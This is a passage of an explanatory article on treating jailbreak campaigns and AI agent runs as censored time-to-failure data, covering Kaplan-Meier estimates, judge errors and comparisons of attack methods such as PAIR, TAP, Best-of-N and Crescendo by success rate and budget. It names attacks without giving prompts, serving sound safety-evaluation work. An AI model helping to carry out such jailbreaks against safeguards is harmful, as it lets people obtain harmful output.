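# Analysing red-team effort and AI agent runs as censored time-to-failure data

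## Attack attempts, agent runs and the idea of censoring

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for something to happen, such as a patient dying after a diagnosis or a pump breaking down. Observation often ends before the event occurs. For example, a study may close while some of the patients are still alive, and the researchers then have only a lower limit on those patients' survival times. Since 2025, several research groups have applied the same methods to safety tests of AI systems, which have the same problem because testing takes time and money and the tester has to stop at some point.

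Two kinds of test produce such data. The first is red teaming, in which people or programs act as adversaries and try to make a system do something its developer wants it to refuse. A jailbreak is a successful attempt, in which the model gives the harmful answer or carries out the harmful task despite its safety training. The attack budget is the most effort a tester may spend on one request before giving up, and testers count it in different units. *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) allowed ten attempts on each of 60 harmful requests. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) allowed ten "strategies" per request, each with at most ten turns of conversation. Both studies stopped work on a request as soon as one attempt succeeded.

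An agent run is one attempt at a task by an AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as a command line. *scBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents analyse data on gene activity in single cells, has a typical setup. The model writes a response, a program called the harness runs the code in it, and the output goes back to the model as its next observation. Each pass through this loop is a step. The harness allows up to 100 steps and by default also ends a run after 600 seconds. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark with much longer tasks, has a five-hour limit. About 3.8% of all its runs reached that limit, as did 6.4% of runs in the hardest tier.

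Benchmarks need a rule for runs that hit the step or time limit. In *scBench*, a run scores zero if the agent uses up its steps without writing an answer file. In *Agents' Last Exam*, the evaluator grades whatever files exist when time runs out. These rules are workable for a ranking, but they record an unfinished run as a final result. A red-team report does the same when it counts every unbroken request as a failed attack. Topol objects that a plain success-or-failure score treats a model that resists 20 attempts before giving way the same as one that gives way at the third, although the two offer different protection.

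Failing to find a jailbreak also differs from proving that none exists. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) describes an automated search that can end without a jailbreak in two ways. It can cover every possibility within set constraints, which proves that no jailbreak exists within them, or it can run out of time, which leaves the question open. Timeout rates ranged from 41% for Llama 3.1 70B to 70% for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Counting those timeouts as evidence of safety would credit the smaller model with much more safety than anyone has shown. Most red-team campaigns include no exhaustive search, so all of their unbroken requests are as unresolved as the timeouts.

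### Event time, stopping time and what the tester records

The notation starts from two choices. The event is the outcome whose timing matters, such as the first successful jailbreak. The clock is the unit in which the tester counts effort or exposure: attempts, steps, tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), dollars or hours. Then, for each case:

- T is the event time, the reading of the clock when the event comes.
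- C is the stopping time, the reading at which observation would end if the event had not come by then.
- The recorded time is min(T, C), whichever of the two is smaller.
- The indicator δ is 1 if the tester saw the event (T ≤ C) and 0 if observation stopped first (T > C).

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) use this set-up for both ordinary and hostile prompts in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*. Their T is the number of responses a model generates to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one, and their C is the number of responses the tester is prepared to draw. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) expresses the recorded time of an agent's run in the same way.

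Suppose the limit is ten attempts. A request that would break at attempt 3 enters the data as the pair (3, 1). Requests that would break at attempt 14 or attempt 4,000 both enter as (10, 0). Statisticians call (10, 0) a censored observation, because the tester knows only that T is greater than 10. A request that breaks on the tenth attempt also has a recorded time of 10, so the indicator δ is needed to distinguish it (δ = 1) from a censored one (δ = 0).

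T can extend far beyond what a tester observes. Davidov and colleagues give the example of a model with a one-in-a-million chance of an unsafe output per response and a tester who samples ten responses per prompt. If the responses are independent, the tester has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing an unsafe output, while the average wait for one is a million responses. Some requests may never produce an unsafe output, in which case T is infinite. Talokar and colleagues record T as infinite for every request that withstands their budget of ten strategies. This does not affect statements about what happens within the budget, but it does not show that an eleventh strategy would have failed.

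Observation can stop for reasons other than a spent budget. In *Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial for cancer researchers, Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) list the ways patients' data become censored. The study may close before the event, the researchers may lose touch with the patient, or a different event may make further follow-up impossible. The counterparts in AI testing are a budget running out, a server crashing mid-run, and an agent finishing its task, after which it can no longer fail at it. The standard methods treat all these stops alike, which is safe only if stopping is unrelated to how close the event was.

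The word "success" needs care because the event being timed differs between the two sorts of test. In a jailbreak campaign it is the tester's success, while in an agent run tested for safety or reliability it is the system's own failure, and the tester may only watch. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) falls between the two, since it measures how long a model stays consistent in a conversation while a tester applies adversarial pressure. The median was 4.2 turns in the highest-risk conversations. For the lowest-risk conversations the paper reports "7.8+", with a plus sign because observation ended at about the eighth turn.

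In all these tests, a late event is good news about the system. Research on what agents can do often times the agent's success instead, so a late event means a slower agent. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* does this, and so does the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), an agent solved around 8% of the tasks in a set of cybersecurity exercises only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. At AISI's earlier budget of 2.5 million tokens, those runs would have counted as failures. In the notation above, they are successes with times censored at 2.5 million tokens.

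### The survival function and the hazard

Two functions describe how event times are distributed, and either can be worked out from the other. The survival function is the probability that the event has not happened by time t:

S(t) = P(T > t)

The survival function S(t) starts at 1 when t = 0 and never rises. Topol, for instance, estimated that Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, resisted more than five attempts on 57% of the requests (S(5) = 0.57) and more than ten on 48% (S(10) = 0.48). Talokar and colleagues instead plot a "discovery function", 1 − S(t), which is the probability that the attacker has found a jailbreak by t.

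The hazard concerns one step at a time. On a clock that counts whole steps, such as attempts, it is the probability that the event comes at step t, given that it has not come before:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

The discrete-time hazard is a probability, so it lies between zero and one, as *Survival prediction models*, a 2022 introduction to the discrete-time approach, points out. On a continuous clock, such as hours, the hazard is a rate per unit of time and can be greater than one. Papers on AI testing do not always distinguish the two. Topol measures time in attempts but first defines the hazard as a continuous rate, then computes the discrete version, which is the right one for the data.

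The link between the two functions takes only a few lines. To get past step t without the event, a case must first get past step t − 1 and then get through step t as well. So

S(t) = S(t − 1) × P(T > t | T > t − 1)

On a clock of whole steps, "T > t − 1" means the same as "T ≥ t". A case that has got that far meets the event at step t with probability h(t), and gets through with probability 1 − h(t). Therefore

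S(t) = S(t − 1) × (1 − h(t))

The same argument applies to S(t − 1), then to S(t − 2), and so on down to S(0) = 1. The result is a product over all the steps:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

If the hazards at the first three attempts are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the probability of holding through all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* (Piller, Orsini and colleagues, 2026) gives the same product, and gives the probability of an event at exactly step t as h(t) × S(t − 1). In the example, the probability of an event at exactly the third attempt is 0.5 × 0.72, also 0.36.

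When the hazard is the same number p at every step, the product simplifies to S(t) = (1 − p)^t and T follows a geometric distribution. The probability of failure on one attempt then determines how long the system is likely to hold. Davidov and colleagues note that this requires the successive responses to be independent and equally risky. An attacker who learns from each refusal violates this condition, as does an agent whose tools change during a run. T and its hazard are still meaningful in such cases, which is a large part of the reason for using them.

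The product is useful for censored data because its factors need different amounts of observation. To estimate h(3), a tester needs the cases that reached the third attempt without the event, including any that were later cut off at attempt 5. Statisticians call these cases the risk set at that step. A censored case contributes to every factor up to the point where it stopped and to none after that. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, the standard estimate of S(t), uses censored cases in this way.

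### Right, left and interval censoring, and truncation

The censoring described so far is right censoring, meaning that the event happens after the last observation, if it happens at all. The standard example is a request that is still unbroken after ten attempts. The tester knows that T > 10, which has probability S(10).

An event time is left-censored when the event happened before the first observation and its exact time is unknown. For example, suppose an engineer first inspects an agent's work after an hour and finds that the agent has already deleted a file it was supposed to keep. The failure time is then known only to be at most one hour, which has probability 1 − S(1) when time is measured in hours.

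Interval censoring means that the event is known only to have happened between two checks. If the file is there at the two-hour check and gone at the three-hour check, then 2 < T ≤ 3, with probability S(2) − S(3). Left and right censoring are special cases in which the interval starts at zero or has no upper limit. If each run is checked only once, the check shows only whether the failure had happened by then, and the results are called current-status data. More detailed records can sometimes remove the censoring. The harness in *scBench* stores the complete conversation, tool calls and outputs of every run, so a researcher may be able to find the exact step of the failure by reading them.

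Writers don't all use "interval censoring" in quite the same way. Clark and colleagues illustrate it with a patient who is free of disease at three months and drops out of the study before the six-month examination. Under the definition just given, that patient is right-censored at three months, because nobody has established that the disease came back. A patient with a clear examination at three months and a recurrence found at six would be interval-censored.

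A truncated case is missing from the data entirely, and the analyst may not know that it existed, whereas a censored case has a row with part of the information missing. *Survival Models for Predictive Maintenance and Remaining Useful Life*, a 2026 review of methods for energy networks, gives the example of a fleet of power transformers monitored from 1980 onward. Transformers that failed before 1980 are absent from the records, so the old units in the data are the durable ones.

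The same thing happens in red teaming when a tester tries each request once, throws out those that the model answers straight away, and starts the recorded campaign with the rest. This removes every case with T = 1, so the remaining data can show only the probability of holding beyond attempt t among requests that held beyond the first, which is S(t)/S(1). That ratio is at least as large as S(t), and much larger if many requests broke on the first attempt, so the model looks more robust than it is. If the tester noted how many requests were thrown out, those requests could go back into the data as events at attempt 1. Truncation can also happen at the other end. A public archive of jailbreaks contains only attacks that had succeeded by the day someone compiled it, so every case in it has δ = 1 and it cannot be used to estimate a success rate, whatever its size.

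### Ten requests

In an invented example, a tester attacks ten harmful requests, with a limit of ten attempts on each. Five requests break, at attempts 1, 3, 3, 6 and 9. The other five are still unbroken when the tester stops, after 2, 5, 5, 10 and 10 attempts.

| Request | Recorded time, min(T, C) | Event seen, δ | What the tester knows about T |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 | 1 | T = 1 |
| R2 | 2 | 0 | T > 2 |
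| R3 | 3 | 1 | T = 3 |
| R4 | 3 | 1 | T = 3 |
| R5 | 5 | 0 | T > 5 |
| R6 | 5 | 0 | T > 5 |
| R7 | 6 | 1 | T = 6 |
| R8 | 9 | 1 | T = 9 |
| R9 | 10 | 0 | T > 10 |
| R10 | 10 | 0 | T > 10 |

All five unbroken requests are right-censored, but at different points. The tester made the full ten attempts on R9 and R10 but stopped earlier on R2, R5 and R6. The table doesn't record why; the tester may have run out of money or judged those three requests hopeless. R2 withstood only two attempts, and four of the five requests that broke had also withstood at least two, so R2 remaining unbroken is weak evidence that it is hard to break.

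## Choosing the clock, the unit and the event

The example measures the ten requests' times in attempts, but attempts vary in effort. A request that broke at the third strategy in the campaign by Talokar and colleagues, for example, might have taken a handful of turns or thirty. Because of this variation, changing the clock can reorder the events, whereas it would only relabel the time axis if every attempt took the same effort. It also changes the censoring, because a limit of ten attempts stops all unbroken requests at the same point on the attempt clock but at different points on a clock of tokens or dollars.

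### Attempts, calls, compute and money

The usual summary of a red-team campaign is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked requests on which the attacker succeeded within the budget. If every unbroken request received the full budget B, the ASR is the sample's value of 1 − S(B), a single point on a curve. Published work often compares ASRs measured at different budgets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss a case in which a method with 392 responses per request scored 89% and another with one response scored 31%. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

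*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attack methods on a common clock of target calls, meaning responses drawn from the model under attack. Refusals count as calls, and a batch of ten responses counts as ten. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, the budget determined which of two methods looked stronger. After five calls, TAP had broken 60.5% of 200 requests and Best-of-N, which repeatedly samples random variations of a prompt, had broken 43.5%. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%.

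Target calls are a practical clock because an attacker without access to a model's internals has to make them, a tester can count them directly, and each one exposes the attacker to rate limits or a suspended account. But they leave out the attacker's own work, including calls to the second language model that many automated methods use to write prompts. ReNeLLM, the quickest method on the target-call clock, succeeded on 98.7% of requests on average across five models and needed 3.9 target calls per request. In a second experiment with a limit of 20 target calls, it also made about 19 calls per request to the attacker's model, and TAP made about 50. Best-of-N uses no attacker model, so on a clock that counts calls to that model, all its successes would come at time zero. He et al. acknowledge that target calls also omit tokens, prices and the labour of writing prompts by hand.

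*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures the work of all the models involved on one clock, floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Passing L tokens through a model with N parameters takes about 2NL operations, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 trillion operations (4 TFLOPs) for 250 tokens. On one version of Tulu 3, an open model of that size, the attack method PAIR succeeded on 75% of requests within ten steps and another method, JailBroken, on 67%. But to reach 50%, PAIR needed 79.9 TFLOPs per request and JailBroken 40.9. On the version without safety training, all three methods in the study reached 100% within ten steps, yet the compute needed to reach 50% ranged from 9.2 to 59.3 TFLOPs.

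These figures are averages over all requests of the compute spent by the step at which half had broken, not the median compute to a first success. A larger target also uses more compute per call, whether or not it is harder to break. For the method that used the most compute, the amount needed to reach 50% rose about 20-fold between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models in the study, but the largest also has about 15 times as many parameters. The largest model was still harder to break, since the ASR at ten steps fell from 99% to 73%. When an attacker reaches a model through a company's service, the company's computers do the target's share of the computation.

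The conversion from FLOPs to dollars or hours of processor time depends on the hardware or the contract. Outsiders usually don't know how many parameters a closed model has, so they can only estimate FLOPs, but they do know what they were billed. A dollar clock needs a dated price list, because the same campaign may cost less a year later even if the model's safety hasn't changed. Expert hours suit human red teamers, who may spend most of their time thinking between calls. Expert hours are also the usual clock in searches for universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly any request. For agent runs, the clock can also be the time a skilled person would need for the task.

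The right clock depends on the question. A company deciding when to suspend an account needs effort measured in calls to the target model, while one asking whether an attack is worth a criminal's money needs it measured in dollars. A tester who logs calls, tokens and elapsed time at every attempt can produce a curve for each measure later, but a final attack success rate isn't enough to reconstruct them.

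### Discounting late successes

Some researchers prefer to fold cost into the success rate itself. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, give each request the score

max{0, Y − c(K/N)²}

Here Y is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed, K is the number of steps after the first, N is the maximum number of steps, and c sets the size of the penalty. Averaging the scores gives the discounted ASR. With c = 0.2, the value used in the paper's experiments, a success on the first step scores 1 and a success that uses the whole budget scores 0.8.

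The discount reverses two rankings. Before it, PAIR had a higher ASR than the single-step method PAP on both Vicuna (17% against 16.2%) and Mistral (31% against 25%). After it, PAIR dropped to 13.6% and 24.8%, while PAP's scores stayed the same. PAIR's new scores are exactly 80% of its old ones because it used all 20 steps on every request. The reversal therefore reflects the choice of c and gives no information about when PAIR's successes came. With c = 0.1, PAIR would score 27.9% on Mistral and stay ahead.

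The discount also lacks a common clock, since N is each method's own budget. A success at step 125 of a 250-step budget loses 5%, while one at step 20 of a 20-step budget loses 20%. A curve of success against calls avoids both problems, because readers can apply whatever penalty per call they think is right.

### What one case is

A case can be a request, a tester or a whole campaign. The cases in an attack success rate (ASR) are normally requests rather than attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an ASR is the fraction of the attacker's goals that were achieved, and each goal may have taken hundreds of attacks. If the question is how long a skilled person takes to get past a model's safeguards, the case is the tester. For a universal jailbreak, the case is the campaign, which yields one event time or one censored time however many requests the testers tried.

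A large number of requests can make results look more precise than they are, because requests share causes of failure. In the experiments by He and colleagues, one fixed template broke 62% of the requests to Llama 3.1 8B with a single call each. Those roughly 124 successes largely reflect one weakness, and fixing it would change most of their event times together. Some newer attack systems also carry skills from one request to the next, so the attacker is better at the fiftieth request than at the first, and the order of the requests affects the results.

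Human testers create the same dependence. Suppose ten testers each attack 20 requests, and any two results from the same tester have a correlation of 0.2. The standard formula for clustered samples divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per cluster and ρ is the correlation. Here the divisor is 4.8, so the 200 requests carry about as much information as 42 independent ones. Resampling whole testers instead of single requests gives error margins that account for this dependence. The margins in *Fair ASR* come from resampling requests, so they reflect chance variation in which requests were in the set, but not in which templates or attacker model the researchers used.

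### Resampling and adaptive attacks

Fresh resampling means sending the same prompt again and drawing a new response. For a given request, the hazard is then a constant p, and T follows a geometric distribution. The order of the responses doesn't matter, so the tester can draw them all at once. Best-of-N is close to this case because its random variations don't depend on earlier replies. Even with p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is about 60% in 90 responses and 98% in 392.

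This makes resampling an important baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with no jailbreak and at a high sampling temperature. An automated judge found at least one success for 83% of the requests. In the earlier study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model, under a somewhat different judge. Much of an elaborate method's apparent success may come from the number of tries it gets.

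In an adaptive attack, later attempts depend on the replies to earlier ones, so the hazard can rise as the attacker learns or fall as the attacker runs out of ideas. The attempts have a fixed order, and the whole sequence counts as one independent observation. An attacker who knows the budget may also plan differently, so the success rate after ten calls of a 100-call campaign may differ from the rate for a campaign planned for ten.

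Two studies report results that could not come from cutting the same runs short at a smaller budget. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five conversational attacks twice, once with up to 50 interactions per request and once with up to ten. Crescendo, one of these attacks, succeeded on 74.2% of requests to GPT-4o with the larger budget and 79.3% with the smaller. Cutting runs short can only remove successes, so the increase must come from differences between the two sets of runs. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods on the model Vicuna. Their success rates were 64% and 32% under the original settings, but 16% and 66% when each had at most five candidate responses. The new settings also cut the first method's parallel searches from five to one, so the smaller budget explains only part of the reversal.

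An attack that uses a fixed list of prompts can run out of things to try. A study by He and colleagues used a list of eight prompts and tried each one once, with the model's randomness switched off, so repeating a prompt would have given the same answer. If none of the eight worked on a request, T is infinite for that list, but it may be small for another attack.

### How judge errors change the recorded time

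Most large studies use an automated judge, either a trained classifier or a language model with written instructions, to detect the event. The recorded time is then the time of the first response that the judge flags. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses, independently of one another. With 100 attempts per request, the chance of at least one false success on a given request is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. An attack can therefore be recorded as successful on most requests even though the judge classifies 99% of individual responses correctly.

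Judges also miss real successes. Let s be the share of real successes that the judge flags and f the share of failures that it flags. The chance that any one attempt produces a flagged success is

q = s·p + f(1 − p)

Under fresh resampling, the recorded time follows a geometric distribution with q in place of p. If s = 0.9, f = 0.01 and p = 0.2, the average recorded wait is 5.3 attempts and the true average is 5, so the errors hardly matter. With the same s and f but p = 0.001, the average recorded wait is 92 attempts instead of 1,000, and only about 8% of the flagged successes are real. In *An Approximate Quasi-Likelihood Approach for Error-Prone Failure Time Outcomes and Exposures* (2020), medical statisticians also found that false positives distorted the estimates much more than missed cases did when the event was rare. Judges therefore need to be most accurate when scoring the safest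 models, because those models fail least often.

If a judge has no false positives, the chance of recording a success on each attempt is q = s·p, where p is the true chance of success and s is the share of successes the judge catches. Missed successes then lengthen the average wait by a factor of 1/s. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses. Three small language models acting as judges caught 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful responses. If the misses were independent, recorded waits would average about 17, 6 and 1.5 times as long as the true waits. If a judge always misses a certain kind of answer, some requests would never have a recorded event. A trained classifier caught 97%, but Gao's figures imply that it also flagged about 16% of the responses people judged harmless. That rate would probably be lower on plain refusals,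 which are easier to recognise than near misses.

Missed events and false positives can partly cancel each other out. *Measurement error and bias in real-world oncology endpoints* simulates the time until a patient's cancer progresses. Missing half the progressions lengthened the median by 13 months, and a specificity of 80% (a fifth of the negatives wrongly read as positive) shortened it by 6.4 months. Together they lengthened it by 4.8 months. A plausible median is therefore not evidence that the judge is accurate. *Risk functions with outcome measurement error* notes that the Kaplan-Meier estimate does not remove the error, because it treats the recorded times as correct.

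Judge error can also create apparent differences between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured rate is 46% for one and 60% for the other, because the judge misses more successful attacks on the first and raises more false alarms on the second.

Nguyen and colleagues show how large the effect can be in practice. They sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B and drew 100 responses to each, at the default randomness of a common program for running models. With one response per request, all three of their judges had recorded no successes. With 100 responses, the ASR was:

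- 100% under keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success
- 80% under a trained classifier
- 50% under a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was
- about 42% in an informal check by one of the researchers

The figures differ partly because the event was defined in different ways, since a response without a refusal phrase may be incoherent or off topic. The rest of the difference may be error. If the manual check is right, a false-positive rate of about 0.15% per response would be enough to raise the figure from 42% to 50%. Even the lowest figure shows that a single refusal is weak evidence of safety, though that figure rests on one person's judgement of one old, small model.

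Methods that make many attempts gain the most from a judge's false alarms. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), people checked 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful and agreed on 1,437 of them, or 22%. The paper then multiplied each method's ASR by the share of its flagged responses that the checkers confirmed, and Best-of-N went from the best method to the worst in one comparison. This correction may go too far if testing stops at the first flag, because a later attempt at a falsely flagged request might have succeeded. Still, it casts doubt on Best-of-N's late lead in *Fair ASR*, where Best-of-N averaged 27.4 calls per request against 16.2 for TAP and so had more chances for a false alarm.

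The choice of budget and judge together can change the ranking of a whole set of attacks. The table gives each attack's success rate on GPT-5 in the study by Zhang and colleagues, first with the attack's own judge and then with a rule that three judges must all agree.

| Attack | Large budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Large budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
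| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo rises from last place to second, and FITD drops from second place to last. The final column is not ground truth either, because requiring judges to agree reduces false alarms but adds misses. Schwinn and colleagues also found requests on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

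Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If a campaign stopped after a success at attempt 7 and a reviewer later finds that the success was false, the request is censored at attempt 7, provided the judge missed no earlier success. Recording it as unbroken at the full budget would treat the model as having resisted attempts that nobody made. The censoring may also be informative, because responses wrongly judged as successes are often partly compliant, and a request that produces them may be close to breaking.

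## Success rates, average attempts and the Kaplan-Meier curve

Most red-team reports reduce the recorded times to a single number, and the choice matters a great deal. In the invented example, five of the ten requests broke, at attempts 1, 3, 3, 6 and 9. Two held for the full ten attempts, and the tester gave up on the other three after 2, 5 and 5 attempts.

### Success rates and averages

The attack success rate (ASR) counts all five unbroken requests as failed attacks, which gives 5/10, or 50%. Dropping the three abandoned requests gives 5/7, or 71%. Without further assumptions, the data show only that the share of requests breaking by attempt 10 is between 50% and 80%, depending on how many of the abandoned three would have broken by then if testing had continued.

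The two calculations are biased in opposite directions, even if the tester abandons requests at random. The ASR is too low because it counts R2 as having resisted eight attempts that never took place. Dropping the abandoned requests makes the rate too high because it removes only unbroken ones. The tester could not have abandoned R1, for example, because it broke at the first attempt.

Suppose every attempt has a 10% chance of success, so 65% of requests would break within ten attempts. The tester picks half the requests at random and gives up on those after two failed attempts. In a large sample, the ASR would be 42% instead of 65%, and excluding the abandoned requests would give 71%.

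The average number of attempts has a different problem, because it leaves out every request that held. Among the five requests that broke, the mean is 4.4 attempts and the median is 3, but the attempt limit largely determines both figures. With a limit of ten and a 10% chance of success on each attempt, the mean among successes is 4.6. With a 1% chance, it is 5.4. The true average waits are 10 and 100 attempts, so these means barely reflect a tenfold difference in robustness.

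Averaging all ten recorded times gives 5.4 attempts, but this treats R2 as though it had broken at attempt 2. A better simple summary is the number of breaks per attempt, which is 5 breaks in 54 attempts, or 9.3%. This rate weights each request by the number of attempts made on it, and random early stopping doesn't bias it if the hazard is the same throughout. A single rate can't show changes in the hazard from one attempt to the next.

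### The Kaplan-Meier estimate, step by step

Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard solution in 1958. The survival function is a product of the chances of getting through each step, and the estimate replaces each of those chances with the share of requests that did get through. If the risk set at attempt t contains n_t requests and d_t of them break there, then

Ŝ(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − d_t/n_t)

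The hat on S marks an estimate. Attempts without a break contribute a factor of 1, so only four attempts in the example change the result.

| Attempt | Requests at risk | Breaks | Share getting through | Ŝ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.900 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 6/8 | 0.675 | 0.155 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.506 | 0.187 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.338 | 0.186 |

All ten requests were at risk at attempt 1, when R1 broke. R2 had only two attempts, so eight requests were at risk at attempt 3, when two of them broke. R5 and R6 left the risk set after attempt 5, so only R7, R8, R9 and R10 were at risk at attempt 6, when R7 broke. The other three were still at risk at attempt 9, when R8 broke. R9 and R10 had not broken by attempt 10, so the survival estimate stayed at 0.338, which means that an estimated 66% or so of requests break by attempt 10.

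A calculation with weights gives the same figures and makes the treatment of abandoned requests easier to see. Each request starts with a weight of 0.1. When the tester gives up on R2, its weight is split equally among the eight requests still under attack, which then weigh 0.1125 each. The two breaks at attempt 3 remove 0.225, leaving 0.675. Later the weight of R5 and R6 goes to the four requests that outlast them, which then weigh 0.169 each. One break at attempt 9 therefore moves the estimate by 17 percentage points, although it concerns one request in ten.

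Sharing out R2's weight is reasonable if R2 would have fared about as well as the requests still under attack at that point. If the tester chose at random which requests to abandon, that condition holds and the Kaplan-Meier estimate would settle at the correct 65%. If the tester gave up on requests because they looked hopeless, the estimate would be too high.

The Kaplan-Meier median is the first attempt at which the curve is at or below one half. Here it is attempt 9, three times the median among successes, though the curve was only just above one half at attempt 6. If a curve never falls to one half, a tester can report only that the median exceeds the longest observed time. A tester also can't estimate the overall mean here, because the curve ends at attempt 10 with a third of the requests unbroken and the data don't show how much longer those would last.

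### Margins of error

The standard error in the table comes from a formula that the statistician Major Greenwood published in 1926:

Var(Ŝ(t)) = Ŝ(t)² × [d₁/(n₁(n₁ − d₁)) + … + d_t/(n_t(n_t − d_t))]

At attempt 9 the four non-zero terms are 1/90, 2/48, 1/12 and 1/6, which add up to 0.303. Multiplying the square root of that sum, 0.550, by the survival estimate of 0.338 gives a standard error of 0.186. More than half of the sum comes from the last term, when only three requests were left. If the tester had tried all ten requests up to the attempt limit and found the same survival, the standard error would have been 0.15. The actual campaign gave about as precise an estimate as six or seven fully tested requests would have.

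Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors would give a 95% interval for survival from −3% to 70%, but a probability can't be negative. Talokar and colleagues apply a common remedy by calculating the interval for log(−log Ŝ) and converting its ends back to probabilities. In the example this gives 5% to 67%, so the share of requests that break by attempt 10 could be anywhere from 33% to 95%. The median is even less certain and could be anywhere from 1 to more than 10, because a survival of one half lies inside the interval at every attempt from the first to the tenth.

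These intervals are pointwise, meaning each has its stated coverage at a single attempt number. A 95% confidence band for the whole curve has to be wider.

### What changes when every request has the same limit

Now suppose that every unbroken request receives the full budget B. A request can then leave the risk set before the end only by breaking, so n_{t+1} = n_t − d_t, and the factor 1 − d_t/n_t equals n_{t+1}/n_t. Almost everything in the product cancels:

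Ŝ(B) = (n₂/n₁) × (n₃/n₂) × … × (n_{B+1}/n_B) = n_{B+1}/n₁

Here n_{B+1} is the number of requests unbroken after attempt B. The result is the share of requests still unbroken, so the Kaplan-Meier estimate at the limit equals 1 − ASR. Greenwood's formula also reduces to the ordinary variance of a proportion, Ŝ(1 − Ŝ)/n.

In a campaign of this design, the final success rate needs no correction, so survival analysis doesn't change it. The survival curve also gives the success rate at every smaller budget, but a running count of breaks is enough to calculate that. The Kaplan-Meier calculation makes a difference when stopping times vary, for example because a server crashed partway through or because a researcher wants to combine a campaign of ten attempts per request with one of 50.

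### Comparing two curves

The usual test for a difference between two survival curves is the log-rank test. At each attempt with a break, it compares the breaks on one model with the number to expect if both models had the same hazard. Suppose that at attempt 3, model A has eight requests at risk and model B has 12, and that two requests break, both on A. Model A has 40% of the requests at risk, so equal hazards would put 0.8 breaks there on average. The observed number exceeds this by 1.2. The test adds up these differences over all attempts and calculates

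X² = (O − E)²/V

O is the total number of breaks observed on model A, and E is the total expected. V is the variance of O − E. It is the sum over attempts of d(n_A/n)(n_B/n)(n − d)/(n − 1), where n_A and n_B are the numbers at risk on the two models at that attempt, n is their sum, and d is the number of breaks on both models together. If the two models have the same hazard at every attempt and there are enough breaks, X² exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of comparisons.

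The log-rank test works best when one model has the higher hazard throughout. It can miss a large difference when the curves cross, because an early excess of breaks in one model cancels a later shortfall. Curves cross in red teaming, as those of TAP and Best-of-N did in the comparison by He and colleagues. The test also gives a p-value but no measure of how much longer one model lasts.

The restricted mean provides such a measure. It is the average of min(T, τ), the wait for the event when any wait longer than τ counts as τ. On a clock of whole attempts it is the sum of the survival estimates before τ:

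Ŝ(0) + Ŝ(1) + … + Ŝ(τ − 1)

For the ten requests and τ = 10, the restricted mean is 6.7 attempts. The plain average of the recorded times is lower, at 5.4, because it treats the three requests that were stopped early as if they had broken when testing stopped. The two averages are equal when every unbroken request has the same limit and τ is that limit. The restricted mean can be calculated even when the curve never reaches one half. However, researchers have to choose τ, preferably before seeing the curves, and a difference between two models covers only the first τ attempts.

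### Repeating the same request on three small models

Topol applied the Kaplan-Meier estimate and the log-rank test to a simple attack that resends the same request unchanged. The 60 requests came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with 20 each on misinformation, illegal activities and general harm. Three small models each received every request until it first succeeded, up to ten times. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, rated every response on a five-level scale. The top two levels counted as jailbreaks, and they included responses that refused the overall goal but supplied specific steps towards it.

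No request stopped early for any other reason, so the survival estimate at attempt 10 equals 1 − ASR in all 12 rows of results (one overall row and three category rows for each model). The table below shows the overall results. The break counts are calculated from the published rates, and the last column from the survival estimates.

| Model | Requests broken, of 60 | Published "median time-to-jailbreak" | Ŝ(5) | Ŝ(10) | Kaplan-Meier median |
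|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 | more than 10 |
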